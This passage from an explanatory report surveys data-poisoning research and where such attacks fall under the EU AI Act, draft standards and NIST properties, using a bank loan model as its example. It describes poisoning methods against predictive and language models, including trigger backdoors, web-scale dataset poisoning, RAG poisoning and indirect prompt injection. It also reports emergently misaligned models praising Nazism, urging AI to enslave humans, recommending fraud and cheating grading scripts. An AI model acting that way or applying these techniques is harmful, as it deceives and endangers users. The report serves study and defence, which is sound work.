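Suppose the AI Act's rules already apply and both draft standards are final. The bank compares its 10,000 training records with its payment ledger and finds 100 repaid loans labeled "not repaid", all from the files of a closed branch. A careless clerk or someone working for a rival could have caused this, and the model is the same in either case.

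| | If it was an error | If it was an attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act rule on the data | Article 10 | Article 10 |
| AI Act rule on the system | Article 15(4), robustness | Article 15(5), cybersecurity |
| Level of resilience | "As resilient as possible" | "Resilient" |
| Measures the Act requires | Technical and organisational | Technical |
| Standard for the system | prEN 18229-2 | prEN 18282 |
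| NIST property | Valid and reliable | Secure and resilient |
| Team likely to take charge | Data or model validation | Security |

The bank can start with Article 10, which applies in both cases. It doesn't need to know who was responsible to correct the labels, retrain the model and reconsider applicants the old model rejected.

The cause matters more for what the bank does next. If a clerk made a mistake, the bank should repair the import process and check other files that went through it. If an attacker was responsible, the 100 labels may be only the ones the attacker failed to hide. The bank would need to find out how the attacker got in, preserve the evidence and check the records it uses for testing. It would also have to search for attacks that a comparison with the ledger can't reveal, such as paying borrowers to default. Until the cause is known, the security team should probably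 investigate as if there had been an attack, at least when the wrong labels form a pattern. Most large data sets contain some mistakes, and fully investigating every scattered one would waste effort.

If the law is stricter about errors than about attacks, a bank that can't establish the cause has some reason to blame an attacker. It may also have reasons to blame a clerk's mistake instead, since a break-in might alarm customers more. A regulator could reduce both temptations by asking whether the bank had taken the precautions that work in either case, such as comparing the data with the ledger.

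Poisoning by a dishonest clerk is harder to classify. Labels the clerk falsified on purpose are not errors in the ordinary sense. But the clerk works for the bank and had permission to edit the records, so probably does not count as an "unauthorised third party". Nolte and colleagues distinguish Article 15(4) from Article 15(5) by intent, but the wording of Article 15(5) also depends on who acted. On a strict reading, deliberate poisoning by an employee fits neither paragraph. The bank would still have to meet Article 10 and the general requirement in Article 15(1) for appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

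The cybersecurity draft avoids the problem in its definition of an incident, which doesn't require intent. CEN-CENELEC define an incident as an event that compromises, or could compromise, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or its assets, and integrity as accuracy and completeness. If the training data count as an asset, 100 wrong labels could be a cybersecurity incident even if a clerk entered them by mistake. But the draft's definition of cybersecurity refers to "malicious third parties", so the bank might have to record an incident that wasn't a failure of cybersecurity under the same draft's definition.

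Reporting duties depend less on what caused an incident. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) explains that Article 73 of the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, and that an incident's consequences determine whether it is serious. If the wrong labels led the bank to violate applicants' fundamental rights, the bank might have to report this whether or not anyone had attacked it.

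### One property or several

These placements support the view that adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI models and defences against them, does not fall under any single property. NIST lists the theft of training data under security and discusses under privacy the systems that let people infer private information about individuals, although both can expose the same applicant's income. Vassilev and colleagues' attack catalogue for NIST includes attacks on privacy as well as on integrity and availability.

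The view is trivially true if taken literally, because an attack is an act, not a quality of a system. It is more useful as a statement about damage, since a framework that listed the district attack only under security would leave out the lost accuracy and the unfair refusals.

Classifying data poisoning as a security problem is less convincing as a guide to who should be responsible. Resisting deliberate attacks is a large part of security, and naming poisoning in Article 15(5) makes it difficult for a provider to claim that nobody is responsible for it. A security team can close the route the attacker used and have the model retrained. But it is much less likely to contact the people in the district whom the bank wrongly refused, so somebody else has to be responsible for that.

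## Which properties can poisoning damage in predictive models?

Researchers have used false training data to damage the accuracy, fairness and privacy of predictive models. With closely related attacks, they have distorted the models' explanations and raised their energy use. Most of the experiments date from 2012 to 2022 and used models that are small by today's standards. They show that false training data can cause damage, but they don't measure how vulnerable current systems are.

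### Accuracy

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a type of classifier popular at the time. A support vector machine draws a boundary between two classes. Only the training examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it determine its position, so one well-placed example can move it a long way.

In one experiment, models learned to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits (7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0) using 100 images from MNIST, a standard collection. Adding a single false image, just under 1% of the enlarged training set, raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20% in the example runs.

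Biggio and colleagues made the false image by taking a genuine image with the wrong label and adjusting its pixels to increase the model's errors. For instance, the lower part of a 7 became straighter, so it looked more like a 1. The altered image did much more damage than the wrong label alone. Results varied widely between runs, which they attributed to the small samples.

They studied the worst case, in which the attacker knew the learning algorithm and every training image and could choose the false image's label. They call knowing the training data "generally, an unrealistic assumption". A test on clean records would probably reveal the damage, as with other availability attacks.

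### Fairness

Damage to one group is harder to notice because tests usually report an average. If a group makes up a share q of the people a model scores, then:

change in overall error = q × (change inside the group) + (1 − q) × (change outside it)

In the bank's data, 400 of the 10,000 records come from the district under attack, so q = 0.04. If the error rate there rises by 30 percentage points and stays the same elsewhere, the overall error rate rises by only 1.2 points. On a test of 1,000 records, chance can easily move the measured error rate by a point, so the bank might not notice the increase.

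In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) measured the changes inside and outside a group separately. Their attacker adds records that resemble members of the group and gives them all the same wrong label. The attacker has never seen the training data or the model's parameters, but has a separate sample from the same population and, in most experiments, knows the model's design.

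One test used Adult, a set of about 49,000 census records, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For Black women whose education ended with high school, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 76.7% when the attacker added two false records for every genuine one in the group. Each group tested had between 10 and 100 records, so the attack needed at most about 200 false ones.

Another test used a model that classified gender from face photographs. Accuracy for one age band of people classed as Latino or Middle Eastern fell from 100% to 60%. The worst loss was 40 points at all three attack sizes, which suggests that the group had only a few test photographs. The model had only pixels and no record of age or ethnicity, so it must have learned features connected with them. Similarly, deleting the district column from the bank's records might not protect the district, because other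 items, such as occupation and income, could stand in for it.

The attack usually did more damage when Jagielski and colleagues used an algorithm to sort similar examples into 100 clusters and looked at the worst-hit ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, adding 126 false images to 25,000 genuine ones raised the error rate in one cluster by 74 percentage points. For the five worst-hit clusters, accuracy on all other images fell by an average of only 1.3 points. These figures are better evidence of vulnerability than of unfairness, because a cluster of similar photographs isn't a social group.

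Jagielski and colleagues also proved a theorem about models that make a separate decision for each group. If n training records fall into k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k of them. By adding at most n/k well-chosen false records, an attacker can have a better than even chance of changing the model's decisions. With 10,000 records and 100 groups, that is at most 100 false records. Logistic regression doesn't fit the theorem's assumption well, because all groups share its weights. Large neural networks may fit it better, and in the experiments the attacks generally did more damage to large networks than to small ones.

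*Fragile Giants* (2024), a later paper on the same kind of attack, points out that the attacker targets a distribution instead of known individuals. The harm can therefore reach people who apply to the bank long after the attack.

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, made unfairness itself the attacker's goal. They based the attack on disparate impact, which compares two groups' chances of a favourable decision:

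D = P(favourable decision | disadvantaged group) / P(favourable decision | advantaged group)

A rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sets 0.8 as the lowest acceptable ratio. If the bank approves 72% of applicants from the district and 80% of the others, D is 0.9. If false records cut the district's approvals to 60% and change nothing else, D falls to 0.75, but the bank's overall approval rate drops by only half a percentage point.

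The real data came from COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, which records whether police rearrested each one within two years. One attacker knew the model and its training data, while another had only similar data and developed the attack on a substitute model. Both attackers made the model less fair and, to a lesser extent, less accurate. Once the false records passed about 20%, the less informed attacker's results became erratic, and accuracy sometimes fell so sharply that the attack would have been easy to detect.

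Solans and colleagues designed their false records to work against logistic regression. The records also worked well against support vector machines and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, but had less effect on decision trees and random forests. In a separate test on 2,000 artificial records, the attack increased unfairness most when the two groups already differed widely.

Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, studied gender bias using COMPAS, German credit records and a survey of drug use. They measured the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions, and the same gap among people whose true outcome was favourable. Their most effective attack strengthened the statistical link between gender and the model's decisions. It also used the test data to choose the false records, which real attackers could rarely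 do. A simpler attack placed false records next to genuine ones of the same gender but with the opposite label. The largest attacks added one false record for every genuine one.

Both teams published their fairness results as curves without tables, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size. Each team also tried an attack designed only to reduce accuracy, and in both cases it did much less harm to fairness. A likely reason is that such an attack adds errors in both groups, which can leave the gap between them much the same.

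### Privacy

Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, use a nearest-neighbour model to explain how adding false records could expose genuine ones that other people supplied. This type of model classifies a case by a majority vote among the most similar training records.

Suppose the bank used such a model with five neighbours, and a rival wanted to know whether the baker's repaid loan was in the training data. The rival supplies four copies of the baker's record, two labeled "repaid" and two "not repaid", plus an almost identical record labeled "not repaid". The rival then only has to submit the baker's details and read the prediction. If the genuine record is in the data, the five nearest neighbours are that record and its four copies, and "repaid" wins by three votes to two. If it isn't, the almost identical record is the fifth neighbour, and "not repaid" wins by three votes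 to two.

With the false records added, the model's answer about the baker depends on whether the genuine record is there. Adding many correctly labeled copies would make the model remember the baker better, but it would not help the rival, because the model would confidently answer "repaid" with or without the genuine record.

A neural network rarely gives such a clean result, but the same principle applies. Tramèr and colleagues added copies of an image with the same wrong label, which made the correctly labeled original look like an outlier. Outliers have a large influence on a model, so their presence in the training data is easier to detect. For one picture of a ship, the model's confidence in the right answer was at least 99.98% whether or not the picture was in the training data. With 16 mislabeled copies added, confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the picture was there and between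 0% and 2.4% if it wasn't, so any confidence above 2.4% showed that it was there.

The attack increases the risk most for ordinary records. Among the 5% of CIFAR-10 images that were originally the hardest to identify as training data, four false copies raised the attacker's success rate from 0.1% to 43%. For the 5% that were easiest to identify, the rate was already 73% and changed little. How hard it is to pick out a customer with a typical loan history depends on what other people add to the data.

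Tramèr and colleagues also studied two parties that train a model together without showing each other their data. Cryptography can keep the data hidden during training, but it doesn't stop a dishonest party from supplying false records. When one party supplied half the data and gave every image the same label, the other party's images became easier to identify.

Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar (2021), in *Property Inference from Poisoning*, used false records to learn about a whole dataset instead of one person. Suppose the rival wants to know whether 30% or 70% of the bank's past borrowers were self-employed. The rival adds self-employed borrowers who all repaid. Among self-employed people with a given profile, the share of "repaid" labels becomes:

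P′ = (p + t(1 − p)P) / (p + t(1 − p))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of false records in the training data | 10% |
| t | Share of self-employed people in the genuine data | 30% or 70% |
| P | Genuine repayment rate for this profile | 35% |
| P′ | Apparent repayment rate after the attack | 53% if t is 30%, 44% if t is 70% |

An accurate model that picks the more likely outcome will predict "repaid" if self-employed people are 30% of the genuine data and "not repaid" if they are 70%. The false records outweigh the genuine ones only when the genuine group is small, so the attacker can infer the group's size from the prediction. Chase and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training method and can obtain sample records of both kinds, but sees only the model's decisions and never the bank's data.

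The table gives the main privacy results. The first three rows show the share of cases the attacker correctly identifies when it wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other cases. The last two show the share of guesses that are correct, where random guessing would score 50%.

| What the attacker wants to know | Data | False records | Without poisoning | With poisoning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
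| Whether an image was in the training data | CIFAR-10 | 8 per image (0.03% of the training set) | 7% | 59% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Whether any of the other party's images was in the training data | CIFAR-10 | Half the training set | 9% | 16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Which people are women | Adult | 16 per person | 1% | 30% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Whether 40% or 60% of the people are women | 1,000 US census records | 3% of the training set | 61% | 99% | Chase and colleagues |
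| Whether 10% or 25% of the people are Black | 1,000 US census records | 5% of the training set | 55% | 97% | Chase and colleagues |

The small numbers of false copies in the first and third rows are slightly misleading. To save computing time, Tramèr and colleagues attacked 250 images or 500 people at once, so the training sets in the largest attacks contained thousands of false records. On CIFAR-10, these records reduced the model's accuracy from 92% to 88%. They got similar results when they attacked 50 images at once, which suggests that the attacks did not depend on each other.

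The attack on group shares relies on the model learning accurately from its data, whereas privacy leaks are usually associated with models that memorize their training data. In tests by Chase and colleagues, the attack became more successful as the training set grew and less successful against networks with more layers. They attribute the latter result to weaker generalization. Adding too many false records also spoils the attack, because they outweigh the genuine ones.

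A later paper, *SNAP* (2022), describes a version of the attack that succeeds more than 90% of the time with few false records and runs 56.5 times faster than the previous best. The attack can also estimate a group's exact share without starting from two possibilities. A bank's mix of customers, like a model's design, is closer to a trade secret than to personal information.

### Explanations

Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, attacked a common way of explaining models. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes when one item takes a different value in every record. To explain the effect of the loan amount, the bank would set it to 5,000 in all N records, average the model's predictions, and repeat this for 10,000 and other amounts:

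PD(z) = [f(x₁ with amount z) + f(x₂ with amount z) + … + f(x_N with amount z)] / N

The plot depends on the records as well as on the model f. Baniecki and colleagues altered the other items in the records, without changing the model, until the plot took the shape they wanted. With neural networks trained on artificial data and on heart-disease records, they could turn a rising curve into a falling one. The attacker in these experiments could change the data freely.

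Simple models resisted this attack much better. Baniecki and colleagues scored how far they could move the plot for a patient's age on the heart-disease data. The average score was 2 for a linear model, 20 for a random forest and 501 for a neural network. The bank's logistic regression model would also be hard to attack. A single weight sets the direction in which its predictions move with the loan amount, whatever the other items are, so altered records could make the curve flatter or steeper but could not reverse it.

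The false records in this attack never enter training, so despite the title, it isn't data poisoning as security researchers usually define it. The likeliest attacker is the model's owner, who could give an auditor altered records to hide discrimination. If the training data were poisoned instead, a plot made from unaltered records would correctly show the model's distorted behaviour, which might even help the bank discover the attack.

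### Certified robustness

Some models come with a mathematical guarantee against evasion. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning and defences, describes one method, called randomized smoothing, which replaces a model's prediction with the majority prediction for similar inputs. In practice, the model classifies many copies of the input with random noise added, and the most common answer wins. When there are two possible answers and the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the guarantee is:

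R = σ × Φ⁻¹(v)

Here v is the winning answer's share of the vote and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. No change to the input smaller than R can alter the decision. With σ = 1, a vote of 98% gives R = 2.05, and a vote of 84% gives R = 0.99. False training records that reduced the vote from 98% to 84% would roughly halve R without changing the decision. An accuracy test would not reveal the loss.

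The guarantee also applies to the trained model, whatever data it was trained on. If 100 false defaults have caused the model to refuse the baker, the bank could certify that small changes to the baker's application won't reverse the refusal. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) examines how vulnerable such defences are to false training data.

### Speed and energy

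Sponge poisoning makes a model slower and increases its energy use while leaving its answers almost unchanged. Some chips save work by skipping multiplications by zero. A dishonest trainer can adjust a neural network so that fewer of its internal values are zero, which means the chip can skip fewer multiplications.

*Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022) compares attacked models before and after repair. For one image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, repair lowered an energy score from 0.92 to 0.77, while accuracy barely changed (90.9% before and 90.4% after). For another, trained on photographs of celebrities, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.56. A repaired model may differ from one that was never attacked, so these figures give only a rough idea of the damage. Repair took as many resources as training a new model, and the paper concludes that the victim would do better to discard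 the old one.

*Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) describes the attacker as a malicious service provider who interferes with the model's parameters during training. This is model poisoning, although the name and some of the methods come from work on data poisoning. In property frameworks, the damage could fall under environmental well-being, because the attack wastes electricity, or under availability if the model becomes too slow to use. The bank's logistic regression model does so little arithmetic that such an attack would hardly matter.

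### Small datasets and well-informed attackers

These experiments may exaggerate the danger, because many of the attackers have advantages that real ones lack. Biggio and colleagues' attacker sees every training image, and Mehrabi and colleagues' strongest attack uses the test data. Tramèr and colleagues' attacker must already know roughly what someone's record contains to find out whether it is in the data. Most of the attackers also choose the labels on their false records, whereas a bank's staff normally record who repaid their loans. Some of the datasets are tiny, and one false image has far more influence among 100 than among millions.

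Other results show that attackers can succeed with less information. The attackers in Jagielski and colleagues' and Chase and colleagues' studies never see the training data. Solans and colleagues increased unfairness using a substitute model. When Tramèr and colleagues gave their attacker a similar-looking image instead of the exact one, the success rate fell by less than a factor of 1.6. Larger datasets don't always help the defender, because if a group is a tiny part of a large and varied dataset, the false records needed to outnumber it are a tiny part too.

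The attacker's knowledge still makes a big difference. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the average damage to the ten worst-hit clusters fell from 52 points to 16 when the attacker used a different network design from the victim's to find the clusters. The type of model also matters. When they retrained only the last layers of a film-review classifier, it lost less than 5 points in its worst-hit cluster until they added two false reviews for every genuine one.

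The reply is therefore evidence against the claim that only an insider could carry out these attacks. It is weaker evidence about a particular bank, because the experiments used public or artificial data and the researchers could put false records straight into the training set. A real attacker would have to get false records past the bank's staff and its payment ledger, and would need similar loan records to practise on, which are harder to find than photographs.

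### Attacks and the properties they harm

Most of the experiments measured accuracy and the one property the attacker wanted to damage. A dash in the table means the experiments did not measure the effect, so the property may or may not be safe. The row on certified robustness is based on the calculation above, not on an experiment.

| Attack | Accuracy | Fairness | Privacy | Explanations | Certified robustness | Speed and energy |
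|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False records chosen to cause as many errors as possible | Large loss | Little change | – | – | – | – |
| False records chosen to favour one group over another | Smaller loss | Large loss | – | – | – | – |
| Mislabeled records resembling one group | Small loss overall | Large loss if the group is a social one | – | – | – | – |
| Mislabeled copies of one person's record | Small loss | – | Large loss | – | – | – |
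| False records that reveal a group's share of the data | Small loss | – | Large loss | – | – | – |
| Altered records given to an auditor (training data unchanged) | No change | No change, but can hide existing bias | – | Large loss | – | – |
| False records that weaken a smoothed model's majority | May not change | – | – | – | Can fall by half or more | – |
| Sponge poisoning (a form of model poisoning) | Almost no change | – | – | – | – | Large loss |

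## How does the poisoning of language models fit into the lists?

The bank's loan model can fail only by giving the wrong probability. A poisoned language model might produce nonsense, repeat a false medical claim, help with a crime, or recommend violence to someone who asked about something else. Only some of these failures have an obvious place in the published lists.

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. An attacker can poison the data at either stage.

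### Poisoning the web

Most early research assumed that an attacker could get false examples into the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) checked whether this was realistic. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, so anyone who trains a model on them has to download the images. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, which an attacker can buy and use to serve different images. For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images. In their own copy of the dataset, replacing 1,000 images was enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

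Wikipedia has a different weakness, which is that it makes the copies used to train language models on a predictable schedule. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an attacker who edits an article just before it is copied can get false text into the copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, although they expected bans and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower. They made no edits, and they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. After they warned the maintainers of the ten datasets they had studied, six adopted checks that a downloaded file matches the original.

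### Share or number?

If an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, larger models should be harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pretraining 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data, and did not raise these numbers for the larger models, which trained on more clean text.

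Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. It was meant to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was over 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

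The poisoned documents had an average of 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the training data | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Poisoned tokens | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed if the share had to be 0.0035% | 250 | About 5,400 |

For this attack, the number of poisoned documents is a better measure than the percentage of poisoned text. A developer who considered a level of 0.001% harmless would accept 2.6 million poisoned tokens in the larger model's data, about six times as many as the attack used.

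Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These models are small compared with the leading commercial ones, and the planted behaviours were simple. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

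The poisoned share of the data can still matter, as it does in the bank's one-number model. Adding 100 false defaults to 10,000 genuine records raised its estimate of the default rate from 8% to 8.9%. With a million genuine records, the same 100 would raise it only to 8.01%, because every genuine record counts towards the same average. Clean web pages, however, don't contain the attacker's trigger phrase, so they give a language model no examples of the phrase followed by ordinary text instead of gibberish. This is probably part of why extra clean text gave so little protection.

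Medical misinformation is a mixed case, since genuine medical texts do contradict it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a widely used text dataset, with false medical claims. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but did as well as clean models on common benchmarks. A screen that compared the models' output with a database of known medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 85.7%. Together, these figures imply that about one alarm in five was false.

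For an attack like this, the amount of genuine text on the subject may matter more than the size of the whole dataset. In their supplement, Alber and colleagues count medical terms in The Pile and find that terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most common, while the names of specific drugs are among the rarest. Someone lying about an obscure drug would have less genuine text to outweigh, just as it takes fewer false loan records to harm a small district.

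### Emergent misalignment

A model is misaligned if it behaves in ways that its developers and users don't want, such as deceiving them or giving malicious advice. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow subject makes a model misaligned on many others. Its discoverers first reported it in February 2025 and published a fuller account in *Nature*, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026).

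Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code without warning. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, while the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after the same fine-tuning. The misalignment rates come from eight questions that the researchers selected, and a language model judged the answers, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users would get such answers.

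Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the examples matters as well as their content. Giving someone insecure code looks malicious if they wanted working software, but not if they requested it for a class.

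The effect isn't limited to code. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, and its output included many numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on those sequences, without the instruction, became misaligned, especially when questions were formatted like the training data. In another experiment, the misalignment appeared only when the user's message contained a trigger.

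*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines emergent misalignment more strictly. It must appear in response to prompts outside the subject of the fine-tuning, its content must also lie outside that subject, and it must be a real change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. Two models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers can still have different profiles of misalignment, so the rate alone is a poor guide to which kinds of harm to expect.

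The researchers in these experiments supplied the training data themselves. Betley and colleagues note that the same misalignment could result from a data poisoning attack or arise by accident, since companies often fine-tune models on narrow tasks. But an attacker might need to control most of the data. In one experiment they cite, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure to cause emergent misalignment. Adding 250 documents to a large fine-tuning set would fall far short of that share.

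### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can also help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained a German word. The copy never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 lists to the training data, written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered 72% of Michael's ordinary questions in German and still used no German with anyone else.

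In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so the model can learn to associate the German with either. Clarke and colleagues suggest that it tends to associate the German with the task, because the task is more prominent. An ordinary question from Michael doesn't involve number lists, so the German doesn't appear. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence, which makes the name the better explanation.

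They describe this with a simple formula for L, the fraction of the trait that passes to the new model. In slightly simplified notation:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + qm))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of poisoned examples | 5,000 |
| m | Number of clean examples | 0 or 100,000 |
| q | How closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| a | Resistance to linking the trait with the task | 50 |
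| c | Resistance to linking the trait with the name | 1,500 |

Without clean examples, L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. With 100,000 clean examples, L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%. These are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but Clarke and colleagues chose a and c only for illustration. The number of poisoned examples still matters, because with only 100 of them, c/n is 15 and no amount of clean data can raise L above about 6%.

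The effect also occurs with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained the model on examples of an assistant cheating to pass a grading script, with an instruction that made passing the only goal. When they tested the model with the same instruction, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The figure rose to 15.7% when only 20% of the training examples involved cheating and the rest were clean answers to similar tasks. The language-model experiments used two small models and tested only fine-tuning. Unrelated clean data usually weakened the effect or failed to produce it.

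Clean data therefore made little difference in Souly's experiments, protected the model in the insecure-code experiment that Betley and colleagues cite, and helped the attacker in Clarke's. Even for backdoors, success doesn't always depend only on the number of poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues cite an attack on human-preference data, which is used to train models towards answers people prefer. The attack failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. Reports of poisoning experiments should give both the number and the share of poisoned examples, and describe the clean data.

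Checking training examples one at a time can miss this kind of harm. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a similar result with number sequences from a misaligned model. The researchers removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, but training on the rest could still cause misalignment.

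Harmful training data needn't come from an attacker. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) identified examples in UltraChat, a set of chat data that had passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter, that induce misalignment. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), examples that weaken a model's safety training are often hard for content filters to catch because many look harmless.

### Three NIST headings

None of NIST's seven properties is specifically about a model's values or intentions. Suppose the bank fine-tunes its customer-service chatbot on code so that it can also help the bank's programmers. The code is insecure, and the chatbot becomes misaligned. When a customer asks how to make money quickly, it recommends fraud.

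"Safe" covers part of the problem. NIST calls a system safe if it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. Advice to commit fraud endangers property, but praise for Nazi ideology might not endanger anything on the list, even if it alarmed the bank. A backdoor is also hard to fit into this definition, because it works under a condition that nobody at the bank would have thought to define.

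The heading also doesn't show how far a problem extends. A chatbot that has learned one false drug dose and a chatbot with emergent misalignment could both give dangerous medical advice. The false dose may only affect advice about that drug, while emergent misalignment is a reason to distrust the chatbot's answers on every subject.

Under "valid and reliable", the bank would have to confirm that the chatbot meets the requirements for its intended use. If the bank tested only whether the chatbot's programs ran and its answers about accounts were correct, the chatbot might pass. If the bank also required that the chatbot never give malicious advice on any subject, the answer about fraud would be a failure of validity. But the bank could also require fairness and privacy, and if every requirement counted as validity, the other headings in the list would be redundant.

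"Secure and resilient" fits if a rival planted the insecure code. If the bank's own programmers carelessly copied it from old projects, nobody attacked the system, but the chatbot could be the same. As with the clerk's wrong labels, the heading depends on the cause and doesn't describe what the chatbot has lost.

An eighth heading, "aligned", would fill this gap. In practice, it would mainly help by requiring the bank to test the chatbot on subjects far from its training data, which none of the three headings clearly requires. Betley and colleagues measured misalignment by counting answers, so the heading could apply even if, as some may object, software has no intentions. A more serious objection is that the bank, its customers and its regulators may want different things from the chatbot, so someone would have to decide whose wishes count, although fairness is on the list despite a similar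 problem.

NIST could instead add alignment as a sub-item of "safe". This would be a smaller change, but it would probably leave out hateful or deceptive answers that don't endanger anyone.

### Attack labels and machine ethics

Vassilev and colleagues attach the "Misaligned Outputs" identifier in the index of NIST's attack catalogue to a passage on indirect prompt injection, so that entry isn't the missing heading for emergent misalignment. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while it is working. The instructions might make the model give a false summary or recommend a fraudulent product. They don't change the model's parameters, so its output should return to normal when it no longer reads them. An emergently misaligned model gives bad answers without reading any such instructions.

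"Misuse" fits the backdoor that makes Llama comply with harmful requests, since the trigger gets around the model's restrictions. It doesn't fit emergent misalignment, because misuse involves a user who wants harmful output, and the bank's customer only wanted financial advice. Betley and colleagues also found that models trained on insecure code typically still refuse explicitly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests don't become broadly misaligned.

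TrustLLM's "machine ethics" dimension is the closest match by name, but a misaligned chatbot might correctly call fraud wrong when a test asks for its judgement and still recommend fraud to a customer. Tests of behaviour could be more useful. Betley and colleagues found a marked difference between their insecure-code models and the controls on Machiavelli, a benchmark that measures how far models violate ethical norms when making decisions in social situations.

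The table applies each label to four kinds of poisoning.

| Label | False medical claims | Gibberish after a trigger | Help with harmful requests after a trigger | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | Only if the gibberish could cause harm | Yes, if the help could cause harm | Only for dangerous answers |
| Valid and reliable | Yes, as inaccuracy | Yes, but ordinary tests miss it | Only if the requirements include refusing | Only if the requirements cover other subjects |
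| Secure and resilient | If deliberate | Yes | Yes | If deliberate |
| Misaligned outputs | No | No | No | No |
| Misuse | No | No | Yes | No |
| Machine ethics | No | No | Partly | Partly |

The row for misaligned outputs is based on where the catalogue uses that identifier, not on the ordinary meaning of the words. The catalogue covers only attacks, so its index entry for data poisoning would fit the emergent misalignment if an attacker caused it, but no entry would fit if it was an accident.

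### Poisoning after training

The word "poisoning" now also covers attacks on models that have finished training. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. An attacker who can add a document to the database can change the answers without touching the training data. For example, a false page in the bank's database could contain instructions for customers to send their account details to the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues describe research in which a single poisoned document was enough for several kinds of malicious goal.

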